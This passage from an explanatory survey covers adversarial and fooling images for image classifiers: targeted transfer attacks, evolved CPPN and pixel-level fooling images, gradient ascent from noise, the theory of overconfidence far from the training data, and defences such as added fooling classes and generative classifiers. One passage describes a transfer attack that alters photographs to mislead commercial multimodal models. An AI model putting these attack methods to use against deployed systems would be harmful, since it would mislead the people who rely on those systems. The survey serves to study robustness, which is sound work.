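Targeted attacks transfer much less readily. Liu and colleagues altered their 100 photographs to make one ImageNet network give each a chosen wrong label. This worked for every photograph, but the other networks gave the chosen label in only 0% to 4% of cases. Raising the distortion from 23 to 31 grey levels made almost no difference.

Targeted attacks transfer between networks less well than untargeted ones, partly because the chosen label may not exist anywhere near the path of the attack. On a plane through one photograph, each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. Far from the photograph, the label regions also differed between networks. An untargeted attack only needs to leave the region of the correct label, whose boundary is largely the same across networks, whereas a targeted attack has to end in the region of the chosen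 label in each network.

Liu and colleagues did better by building each perturbation against four networks at once and testing it on the fifth. The fifth network assigned the chosen label in 46% of cases when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The rates were probably higher for the ResNets because two of the four networks used to build the perturbation were also ResNets. The average distortion was about 30 grey levels, roughly 18 times that of the 2013 "ostriches". In the untargeted version, with a distortion of about 17 grey levels, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the photographs correctly.

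Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own set of labels. Of the images built against four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to their content, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For images built against VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were close.

Researchers have since extended targeted transfer to large models that describe pictures in words. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used only models with public weights to alter photographs, by at most 16 grey levels per value, so that a description would fit a different, chosen picture. They tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and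 six with public weights. The attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both groups. Success rates on this task aren't directly comparable with the 2016 figures, because a free description can match the chosen picture in many ways, whereas a classifier has to return one exact label out of 1,000.

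## Evolving unrecognisable images

Every attack described so far starts from a real picture and is meant to keep it recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues instead searched pixel space, without starting from a real picture, for images that a network labels with high confidence. They hoped people would recognise the results too.

Like the one-pixel attack, their search evolved a population of candidates. A candidate's quality, or fitness, was the network's confidence in a class.

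### One champion per class

An ordinary evolutionary search has one goal, so finding an image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 1,000 searches. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites), which works on all the classes at once. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the algorithm as a map divided into cells, each holding the best solution of its kind found so far. In a search for fast robots, one cell might hold the fastest tall, heavy robot and another the fastest tall, light one. In the image experiments, each cell is a class and holds the image with the highest confidence in that class so far.

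The search begins with random images and then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose an image at random from the archive.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network to get its confidence in every class.
4. Make the copy the new champion of every class in which it beats the current one.

Suppose a copy scores 30% for "starfish" and 8% for "baseball", while the current champions score 22% and 11%. The copy takes over the starfish cell, and the baseball cell stays the same. In Mouret and Clune's general version, a candidate competes only for the one cell that matches its features, but here it competes for all 1,000.

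The champion of one class can therefore have descendants that win another class, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They report that goal switching produced better champions than separate searches did in a later experiment. Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time, so the fooling images don't depend on goal switching.

### Pixel genes and pattern networks

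An evolutionary algorithm stores each image as a set of genes, and an encoding is the rule that turns the genes into pixels. Under direct encoding, every pixel value is its own gene, so an MNIST image has 784 genes. The ImageNet experiments used images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel has a hue, saturation and brightness value, so each image has 196,608 genes.

Each gene starts as a random value between 0 and 255. When the algorithm copies an image, each gene has a 10% chance of changing, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. At first, a copy of an ImageNet-sized image therefore differs from its parent in about 19,700 values. The halving makes the search finer but eventually almost stops it. After 15,000 generations, copies have less than one changed value on average, and more than half are identical to their parents.

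The other, indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns its colour. Running the CPPN once for every pixel produces the whole image. The genes are the CPPN's nodes, connections and weights, and each node applies a sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear function. A separate network, the classifier under attack, scores the image.

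*Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (Stanley, 2006) introduced CPPNs as a simplified model of how embryos form patterns. A chemical that is most concentrated along the midline of a body can make both sides develop alike, and a Gaussian function has the same effect in a formula. If x runs from −1 at the left edge of an image to 1 at the right, the function exp(−4x²) is 1 in the middle and 0.37 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so a pattern computed from it is symmetric.

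A sine produces repetition, like the segments of an insect's body. If y also runs from −1 to 1, a brightness of sin(6πy) goes through six cycles from bottom to top, producing six bands. One function can also take another's output as its input. For example, sin(6π exp(−4x²)) produces vertical stripes of varying width, with the left half a mirror image of the right.

Evolution starts with CPPNs that have no hidden nodes and adds nodes over time, so simple patterns appear first. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) explain that a node added after a symmetric one can inherit its symmetry, which lets later generations build on earlier patterns. A single mutation can also alter the whole image. For example, changing 6π to 7π in the sine turns six bands into seven, which would take thousands of coordinated changes with direct encoding.

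Nguyen and colleagues had good reason to hope that CPPNs would produce recognisable images. On the website Picbreeder, people had bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. When Nguyen and colleagues gave some of these images to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. So when people do the selecting, the encoding can produce images that both people and networks recognise. A 2026 version by Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues used vision-language models as the breeders. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reported that increasing the number of distinct model "personalities" spread nondescript, noisy and possibly adversarial images through the collection.

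### Fooling LeNet and AlexNet

The search quickly fooled LeNet, the digit classifier. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find, for each digit, an image that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. These images looked like static. CPPN images reached 99.99% confidence after only a few generations. They contained strokes and bars but didn't look like digits. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings.

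Different runs often produced similar CPPN patterns for the same digit. Images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Images labelled 3 resembled those labelled 8, possibly because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. The search evidently found features that LeNet uses to tell digits apart.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the MNIST training set was too small and that a network trained on more images would be harder to fool. They repeated the search on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs. For the fitness of each image, they used AlexNet's average confidence over ten crops, some of them mirrored.

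Direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many images reached 99.99% or more.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. The evolved images scored about as high as the correctly labelled photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved images, because each is the best of many candidates and the photographs were not selected for their scores.

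The network was less confident in the images evolved for dog and cat classes than in the rest. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, so the network saw more pictures of these animals in training and may have overfitted less. Alternatively, an image that raises the score for one breed may also raise the scores for similar breeds, which limits the confidence for any one of them. If Japanese spaniel and Blenheim spaniel score equally, for example, neither can get more than 50%. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

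The computing time and hardware needed also differed greatly between the datasets. According to the *Fooling Code* page on GitHub, 200 generations on MNIST take about five minutes on a four-core computer, whereas 5,000 generations on ImageNet took about four days on 128 cores. Gradient ascent also produced such images, with confidence reaching 99.99%, and Goodfellow and colleagues considered evolution excessive, at least for small images.

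### Features without objects

Many of the images evolved for ImageNet classes contained features typical of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999. Adding the rest of the object brings no benefit if the network is already confident.

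The images were also very diverse, although the search could have filled the archive with nearly identical ones, since tiny changes can produce any label. It produced different patterns for unrelated classes and similar patterns for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard or toy dog. Goal switching helps explain the similarity, since images for related classes often descend from the same ancestor. Separate runs produced different patterns for the same class, so each class has many features that can fool the network.

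Many CPPN images repeat one motif. This might be a side effect of the encoding, since sine functions easily produce repetition. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to the score.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a remote control should become less confident when the buttons continue across the whole picture. The results fit this conclusion, but the researchers don't say how many images they edited or how much confidence fell on average. Removing copies by hand can also leave an unnatural gap, which might itself lower the network's confidence.

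### Images that fool a second network

If the evolved images contain features that any network would learn for a class, they should also fool networks that were not used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues first tested pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They then compared AlexNet with GoogLeNet. The ranges in the table cover both directions of transfer.

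| Networks | Same first label | Same label, both with at least 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture | 43.3% to 48.7% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, same architecture | 62.8% to 65.9% | 5.0% to 7.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet | 17.3% to 20.7% | not reported |

AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, random labels would agree 0.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues' targeted adversarial examples transferred less often, at rates of 0% to 4%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the difference may arise because a fooling image can contain large, obvious features of its class, while an altered photograph still shows the original object.

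Much of the confidence is still specific to the network used in the search. Among images that received the same label from two networks with the same architecture, more than 92% on average had a higher confidence score on the network used in the search. On ImageNet, few images received the same label with near certainty from another network.

Combining networks doesn't prevent fooling either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median across all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three.

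### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to give the classifier an output for "none of these". They evolved CPPN images against a network, put them in the new class, trained another network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved new images against that one. Each batch included images from the first and last generations of the search, so the new class contained simple CPPN patterns as well as finished fooling images.

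On MNIST they continued until they had trained 15 networks. The first retraining used 6,000 fooling images, and each later one added 1,000 more. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet the search still found new ones. The median confidence fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but each time it rose above 97% again for the next network, and it was 99.15% for the fifteenth. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

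On ImageNet, by contrast, a single retraining made the network much harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images in the new class, about seven times as many as in an average ImageNet class. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without this imbalance in class size didn't prevent fooling.

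They suspect CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have textures and irregular detail that smooth mathematical patterns lack, whereas a digit is a few simple strokes on a plain background. On MNIST, a new CPPN pattern can therefore differ from all the earlier fooling images and still share the strokes that mark a digit.

In a test of whether it had learned the general style of CPPN images, the retrained AlexNet put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images (64%) in the fooling class, although it had seen no CPPN images like them in training. The network had learned to detect CPPN images, including ones that show an object. This explains its low confidence on new CPPN images, but it also makes that low confidence weak evidence of protection against fooling images made in other ways.

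### The same attacks on newer networks

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, December 2025) repeated both kinds of evolution on AlexNet and two later ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches and compares them with one another.

They also introduced a much simpler attack, SPOOF (Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling), which is a hill climb, a search that keeps a single image and accepts only improvements. It starts with a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1. If the network's confidence in the target class rises, the search keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. The search makes 50,000 of these attempts per class.

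The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes. The rows with 2,000 and 8,000 attempts use the original search sizes.

| Method | Attempts per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
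| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original search sizes, the AlexNet results are close to the 88.11% and 21.59% of 2014. Direct encoding reached 99.91% on AlexNet with about six times as many attempts, so its 21.59% in 2014 came from too short a search. For most classes, there is static that AlexNet labels with near certainty, and the only advantage of CPPNs was finding fooling images faster.

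SPOOF's final images are almost entirely black. SPOOF changed 2.35% of the canvas on AlexNet, 1.25% on ResNet-50 and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. An earlier attempt to fool networks with a few pixels on a blank canvas had worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet. On MNIST, SPOOF needed to change 21.08% of the canvas to reach 99.68% confidence with LeNet.

The medians don't show that SPOOF failed for some classes. Mean confidence in its images was only 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, and Gupta and colleagues count about 11% of AlexNet's classes as not fooled. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, and SPOOF succeeded for every class. Gupta and colleagues call this transformer the easiest of the three to fool, although AlexNet gave higher confidences to CPPN images. Higher accuracy on photographs evidently doesn't prevent fooling, but results from one transformer can't show whether transformers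 in general are more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

The search was slightly slower from a white canvas than from a black one, and random pixels worked worst. ResNet-50 was most resistant when the search started from random pixels, which is consistent with its resistance to direct encoding.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with an added fooling class, using 10,000 images from the attack being tested. The table shows the median confidence before and after retraining. SPOOF had 150,000 attempts per class against the retrained networks, three times as many as against the original networks.

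| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original size | 90.81%, then 83.97% | 51.62%, then 60.05% | 79.48%, then 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, longer run | 99.91%, then 99.72% | 79.51%, then 2.60% | 99.49%, then 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85%, then 97.24% | 98.02%, then 99.72% | 99.61%, then 99.99% |

Only ResNet-50's resistance to direct encoding improved greatly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining delays SPOOF but doesn't stop it. Differences in training may explain why this seems to contradict the fall to 11.7% in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues trained AlexNet for about ten days, so every layer could learn to detect CPPN patterns. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which takes less compute but can only recombine the features that the frozen layers already compute. Their results leave open how well full retraining would work on the newer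 networks.

### Would a generative model know better?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images mainly to the networks being discriminative models, which learn p(y | X), the probability of a label y given an image X. Such a model may label an image with very high confidence if the image is far from every decision boundary, even when it is also far from all the training images.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose that the inputs of class A are spread around −1 and those of class B around 1, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classes are equally common. Then the probability of class B given x is

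p(B | x) = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ)

The probability is 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of class B. It rises to 0.999999998 at x = 10, even though practically no input of either class occurs there.

A generative model instead learns the joint probability of labels and images:

p(y, X) = p(y | X) p(X)

Here p(X) measures how probable the image itself is. In the example, p(X) is more than 10¹⁷ times smaller at 10 than at 1. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier could give its label less weight when p(X) is low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 didn't work well on such large images.

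Generative training alone isn't enough, since p(B | x) is the same at x = 10 whichever way a model learns it. The classifier also has to use p(X). The generative digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested got 97.5% of adversarial examples wrong. It was a good test of generative training because it classified the digits itself, without a discriminative classifier on top. But those inputs were altered digits, and the experiment counted wrong labels without rejecting improbable images. It therefore shows that generative training doesn't provide general immunity, but gives little evidence about whether p(X) could expose fooling images.

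Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier closer to the proposal, with fooling images as part of their motivation. They trained a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, the system searches each model for the digit that best explains it and computes a score ℓ, which estimates the logarithm of the image's probability under that model. The confidence in digit y is then

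p(y | X) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / (the sum of exp(αℓ_c) + η over all ten digits c)

where α sets the scale and η is a small positive constant. Suppose an image fits every digit badly, with an exponential of 10⁻⁶ for one digit and 10⁻⁹ for each of the other nine. Without η, the best digit gets 99.1% confidence. With η = 0.001, all ten get about 10%, which is the answer one would want for an image of nothing.

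Schott and colleagues reported that their model resisted small perturbations better than earlier MNIST classifiers. They also tried the constant η in ordinary networks, but it didn't help with unrecognisable images. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, since a discriminative network can give a fooling image a high raw score, and η lowers the confidence only when all the scores are low.

The approach didn't extend easily to photographs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) trained robust generative classifiers for MNIST, but the robustness disappeared on CIFAR-10. It also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

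A larger difficulty for fooling images is that p(X) can be high for the wrong pictures. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that the probabilities from deep generative models can't by themselves identify pictures like those in the training set. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) gives the example of models trained on CIFAR-10 that assign higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. It attributes the problem to simpler pictures getting higher probabilities. A smooth CPPN pattern or SPOOF's nearly black canvas could therefore get a higher p(X) than a real photograph and pass a rule that rejects images with a low p(X). The 2019 paper corrects the probability for the picture's complexity, which made the models effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

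Generative models now handle large photographs well, so the obstacle of 2014 is gone. Researchers can turn diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, into classifiers, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites evidence that these classifiers resist adversarial examples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers cope better when test pictures differ from the training data, but it describes the computation needed to run them, especially the diffusion-based ones, as impractically high.

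## Building false images from noise with gradients

Evolutionary algorithms find fooling images by trial and error, using only the network's outputs. An attacker who also has the weights can instead follow the input gradient, changing every pixel value at once to raise a chosen class's score. Repeating this step from a blank or noisy image is called gradient ascent.

### Climbing the score of one class

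Simonyan and colleagues used gradient ascent in 2013 to see what a network had learned about a class. They looked for a picture x that solves

maximise S_c(x) − λ‖x‖₂²

where S_c is the raw score of class c and λ sets the penalty on large pixel values. Their network took pictures with the average training picture subtracted, so they started from all zeros, which stands for that average, and added the average back at the end.

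They maximised the target class's raw score rather than its confidence because a search can raise the confidence just by lowering the scores of other classes. If two classes are tied at 50%, either raising the target's score by 3 or lowering the other's by 3 gives the target a confidence of 95%, but lowering the other's score may not add any of the target's features to the image. When they maximised the confidence instead, the images were less clear.

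Their pictures contained recognisable parts of objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. They didn't report how confident the network was in these pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with confidence as the goal. They started from the ImageNet average plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, about one grey level, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. The images for the 20 classes they show are mostly unrecognisable, and different starting noise produces different images for the same class.

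The method also works on smaller images. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) applied gradient ascent to random noise and reached 100% confidence for every class on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. A few of the MNIST images could almost pass for a 3, a 4 or a 7, but most of the results look like noise.

### Making the result recognisable

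Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the images more recognisable. Their first method was weight decay, applied here to the picture instead of the network's weights. At each step, they multiplied the picture, with the average subtracted, by 1 − γ, where γ = 0.01. This is Simonyan and colleagues' penalty in another form. With a step size of η and a gradient g, one step on the penalised score gives

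x + η(g − 2λx) = (1 − 2ηλ)x + ηg

so γ corresponds to 2ηλ. A pixel value stops growing when the decay removes as much as the gradient adds, which happens at x = ηg/γ, or 100 times a single step if γ is 0.01. Values that the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction stay large, while those it pushes back and forth fade towards the average. The mean confidence with this decay was 98.59%.

Their second version used a weaker decay of 0.001, blurred the picture slightly after every step, and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Blurring suppresses fine grain, so the search has to raise the score through larger shapes. Their third version took smaller gradient steps and blurred a little more. Decay and blurring don't shrink with the gradient step, so they influenced the result more. Many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some pictures became clearer.

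A more elaborate search can produce pictures that anyone would recognise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, worked with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Plain gradient ascent towards a caption's embedding gave noise-like patterns. Fort and Whitaker instead wrote the picture as

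x = ½ + ½ tanh(the sum of all P_r)

where each P_r is a small picture of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224, with r running from 1 to 224. The gradient updates all of these layers together, so the coarse ones can shift the colour of large areas while the fine ones add detail. They also averaged the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the picture. After 100 steps, the caption "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" produced recognisable volcanoes. The shifts and noise alone, without the layers, gave pictures with some structure but little coherence.

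Changing the network has a similar effect. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used ordinary gradient ascent on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. This produced realistic pictures for many ImageNet classes, even though the network labels only 45% of photographs correctly. However, they started from random noise with the same average and correlations between pixels as the class's training pictures, so the starting image already had rough colours and layout.

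For a given class, the images a network scores highly include both recognisable and unrecognisable ones. An unrestricted search on an ordinary network usually reaches an unrecognisable one first.

### Untouched noise

To test whether any search was necessary, Goodfellow and colleagues gave classifiers pure Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using 10,000 samples for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class more than 50% confidence.

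| Classifier | Training data | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax outputs | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, independent outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The second network has a separate output for each digit, and these outputs don't have to add up to 1. It could have rejected the noise by giving every digit a value near zero, but it usually didn't, so the softmax function is only part of the problem. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so depth isn't necessary either.

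Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the results to the same linear behaviour that they say causes adversarial examples. The RBF network, which doesn't behave linearly, made no errors.

About two thirds of the values in this noise fall outside the 0-to-1 range of MNIST pixels, so a camera could not record anything like it. Each sample has an L2 length of about 28, the same as an all-white image. The test shows how the classifiers behave far from their training data, but it is weaker evidence of how they behave on noise that could be saved as an ordinary image file.

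The errors also fell on only a few classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were "frog", and no noise was labelled as an airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

ImageNet networks also tend to give most noise images the same label. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested networks on 1,000 noise images with the same mean and variance as ImageNet photographs. One network labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail", another labelled 98.9% "doormat", a third labelled 93.6% "prayer rug", and a ResNet-50 labelled 78.8% "window screen". All four objects have simple repeated shapes such as grids and squares, and the paper suggests that networks predict such classes when an image contains no other information.

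A network's top label for random noise can have low confidence. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that the ImageNet network Inception-v4's top class for random noise was "kite", with an average confidence of 8.4%. This is well above the 0.1% of an even split between classes, but far below the 50% that Goodfellow and colleagues count as an error.

### One step to a chosen class

Because untouched noise never produced some labels, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a quick way to obtain a particular one. They draw a Gaussian sample x and take a single step that raises the probability of class i:

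x′ = x + ε∇ₓp(y = i | x)

If the network doesn't accept the result as class i, they draw a new sample and try again. The formula uses the gradient itself, but the caption for their example images describes a step along the gradient's sign, as in the fast gradient sign method.

On CIFAR-10, one step worked on 75.3% of tries, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, even though no untouched noise had been labelled as a truck. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7% per try, so producing one would take about four tries on average. Ten tries would produce at least one airplane about 94% of the time.

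Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search was "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". They also argued that the regular patterns in the evolved images came from how the search encodes pictures, and that networks can make confident mistakes without them.

The comparison somewhat favors the gradient method, because its example airplanes count as successes at 50% confidence, whereas the evolved images often reached 99.99%. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) shows that repeated gradient steps close this gap, because they can turn Gaussian noise into an image that the classifier assigns to any chosen class with high confidence.

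Goodfellow and colleagues also tested only on datasets with ten classes. They warn that the one-step method may work less often with more classes, because a step that raises the target's score may also raise another class's score. ImageNet has 999 other classes, many of them closely related to the target. Inception-v4's low confidence on noise is another reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 success rates would hold on ImageNet.

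Other experiments support the claim that regular patterns are unnecessary on ImageNet, but they don't show that one step from noise is enough there. Nguyen and colleagues' gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet without an encoding that favours patterns, although it took many steps. *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* (2015) changed a random Gaussian image so that GoogLeNet assigned it a chosen ImageNet class, but the change had to be much larger than photographs typically need. Gupta and colleagues' simple pixel changes also fooled ImageNet networks with high confidence, without evolved patterns.

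Training on noise gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures, but noise altered by a single gradient-sign step still fooled it.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) turned the informal argument about linear scores into a theorem for networks built from ReLU units, including convolutional networks with the usual kinds of pooling. The theorem states that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

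The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is exactly linear inside each one. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, αx moves in a straight line away from the all-zero input. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of each class k is

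f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate. If the top two scores are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, for example, the lead is 0.2α − 1. With only these two classes, the confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 50. The theorem fails only if two classes have identical weights in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable after normal training.

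They also proved that RBF networks behave the opposite way, with confidence in each of the K classes approaching 1/K far from all the training points. This is consistent with the RBF network making no errors on Gaussian noise.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a picture can't be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a confident mistake on any valid picture. To measure how much scaling is needed, Hein and colleagues took uniform random noise within the valid range and increased the scaling factor α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on a set of house-number photographs.

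The networks still classified 98.7% to 99.9% of the images with more than 95% confidence after the scaled noise was clipped to the valid range. But clipping changes the images considerably. At α = 8.1, it sets about 88% of the values to exactly 1, so the image is mostly white with scattered coloured specks.

Noise can also produce high confidence without such scaling. In a separate test, Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training pictures or drew uniform noise, then smoothed the result and stretched its contrast to fill the valid range. They also searched near each noise image for the point labelled with the highest confidence, changing each value by up to 0.3. The table shows the average top confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. The second network was trained to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on noise, and the third was trained to do so on the highest-confidence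 point near each noise image.

| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House-number photographs | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The network trained on plain noise fails in the same way as Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, since a short search from the noise restores nearly full confidence. Training on the worst case works much better and doesn't increase the error rate on real pictures. It can't remove the effect that the theorem describes, because the network still consists of ReLU units, but the effect begins further away, with the median α rising from 8.1 to 45.3. Only 3.4% of the clipped images got more than 95% confidence, though the figure for house numbers was still 50.2%.

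### Noise with the inner activations of a photograph

Gradient ascent on a class score optimises only one output, so a stricter target might produce more recognisable pictures. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by matching thousands of values inside the network.

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at one stage of a network. Feather and colleagues started from noise and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

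‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A contains the photograph's activations at the chosen stage and A′ those of the image. The search ran for 24,000 steps. Because each stage computes its values only from earlier ones, an image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, including the output. The network therefore gives the metamer the same label as the photograph, with about the same confidence.

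They made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and chairs. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of pictures matched each other. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

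Metamers from the early stages of the networks closely resemble the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last stages. This happened with all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets, and with networks trained without labels. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern.

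Adversarial training made the metamers from late layers considerably more recognisable in every network Feather and colleagues tried, though never as recognisable as photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search helped too, as blurring had helped Nguyen and colleagues, but less than adversarial training did.

A network that resists attack better doesn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance and recognisability among adversarially trained networks. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial examples equally well. The one that smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers at its intermediate stages.

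Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. Across all networks and stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some image differences that both people and other networks detect.

If so, matching several networks at once should help, because the image then can't depend on the peculiarities of one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this by switching to a different network every few steps, and obtained natural-looking, recognisable images even from late stages. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved images that fooled three networks at once, but they only had to raise one confidence per network. Matching the inner activations of several networks evidently restricts an image much more than getting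 them to agree on a label.

### One image for many captions

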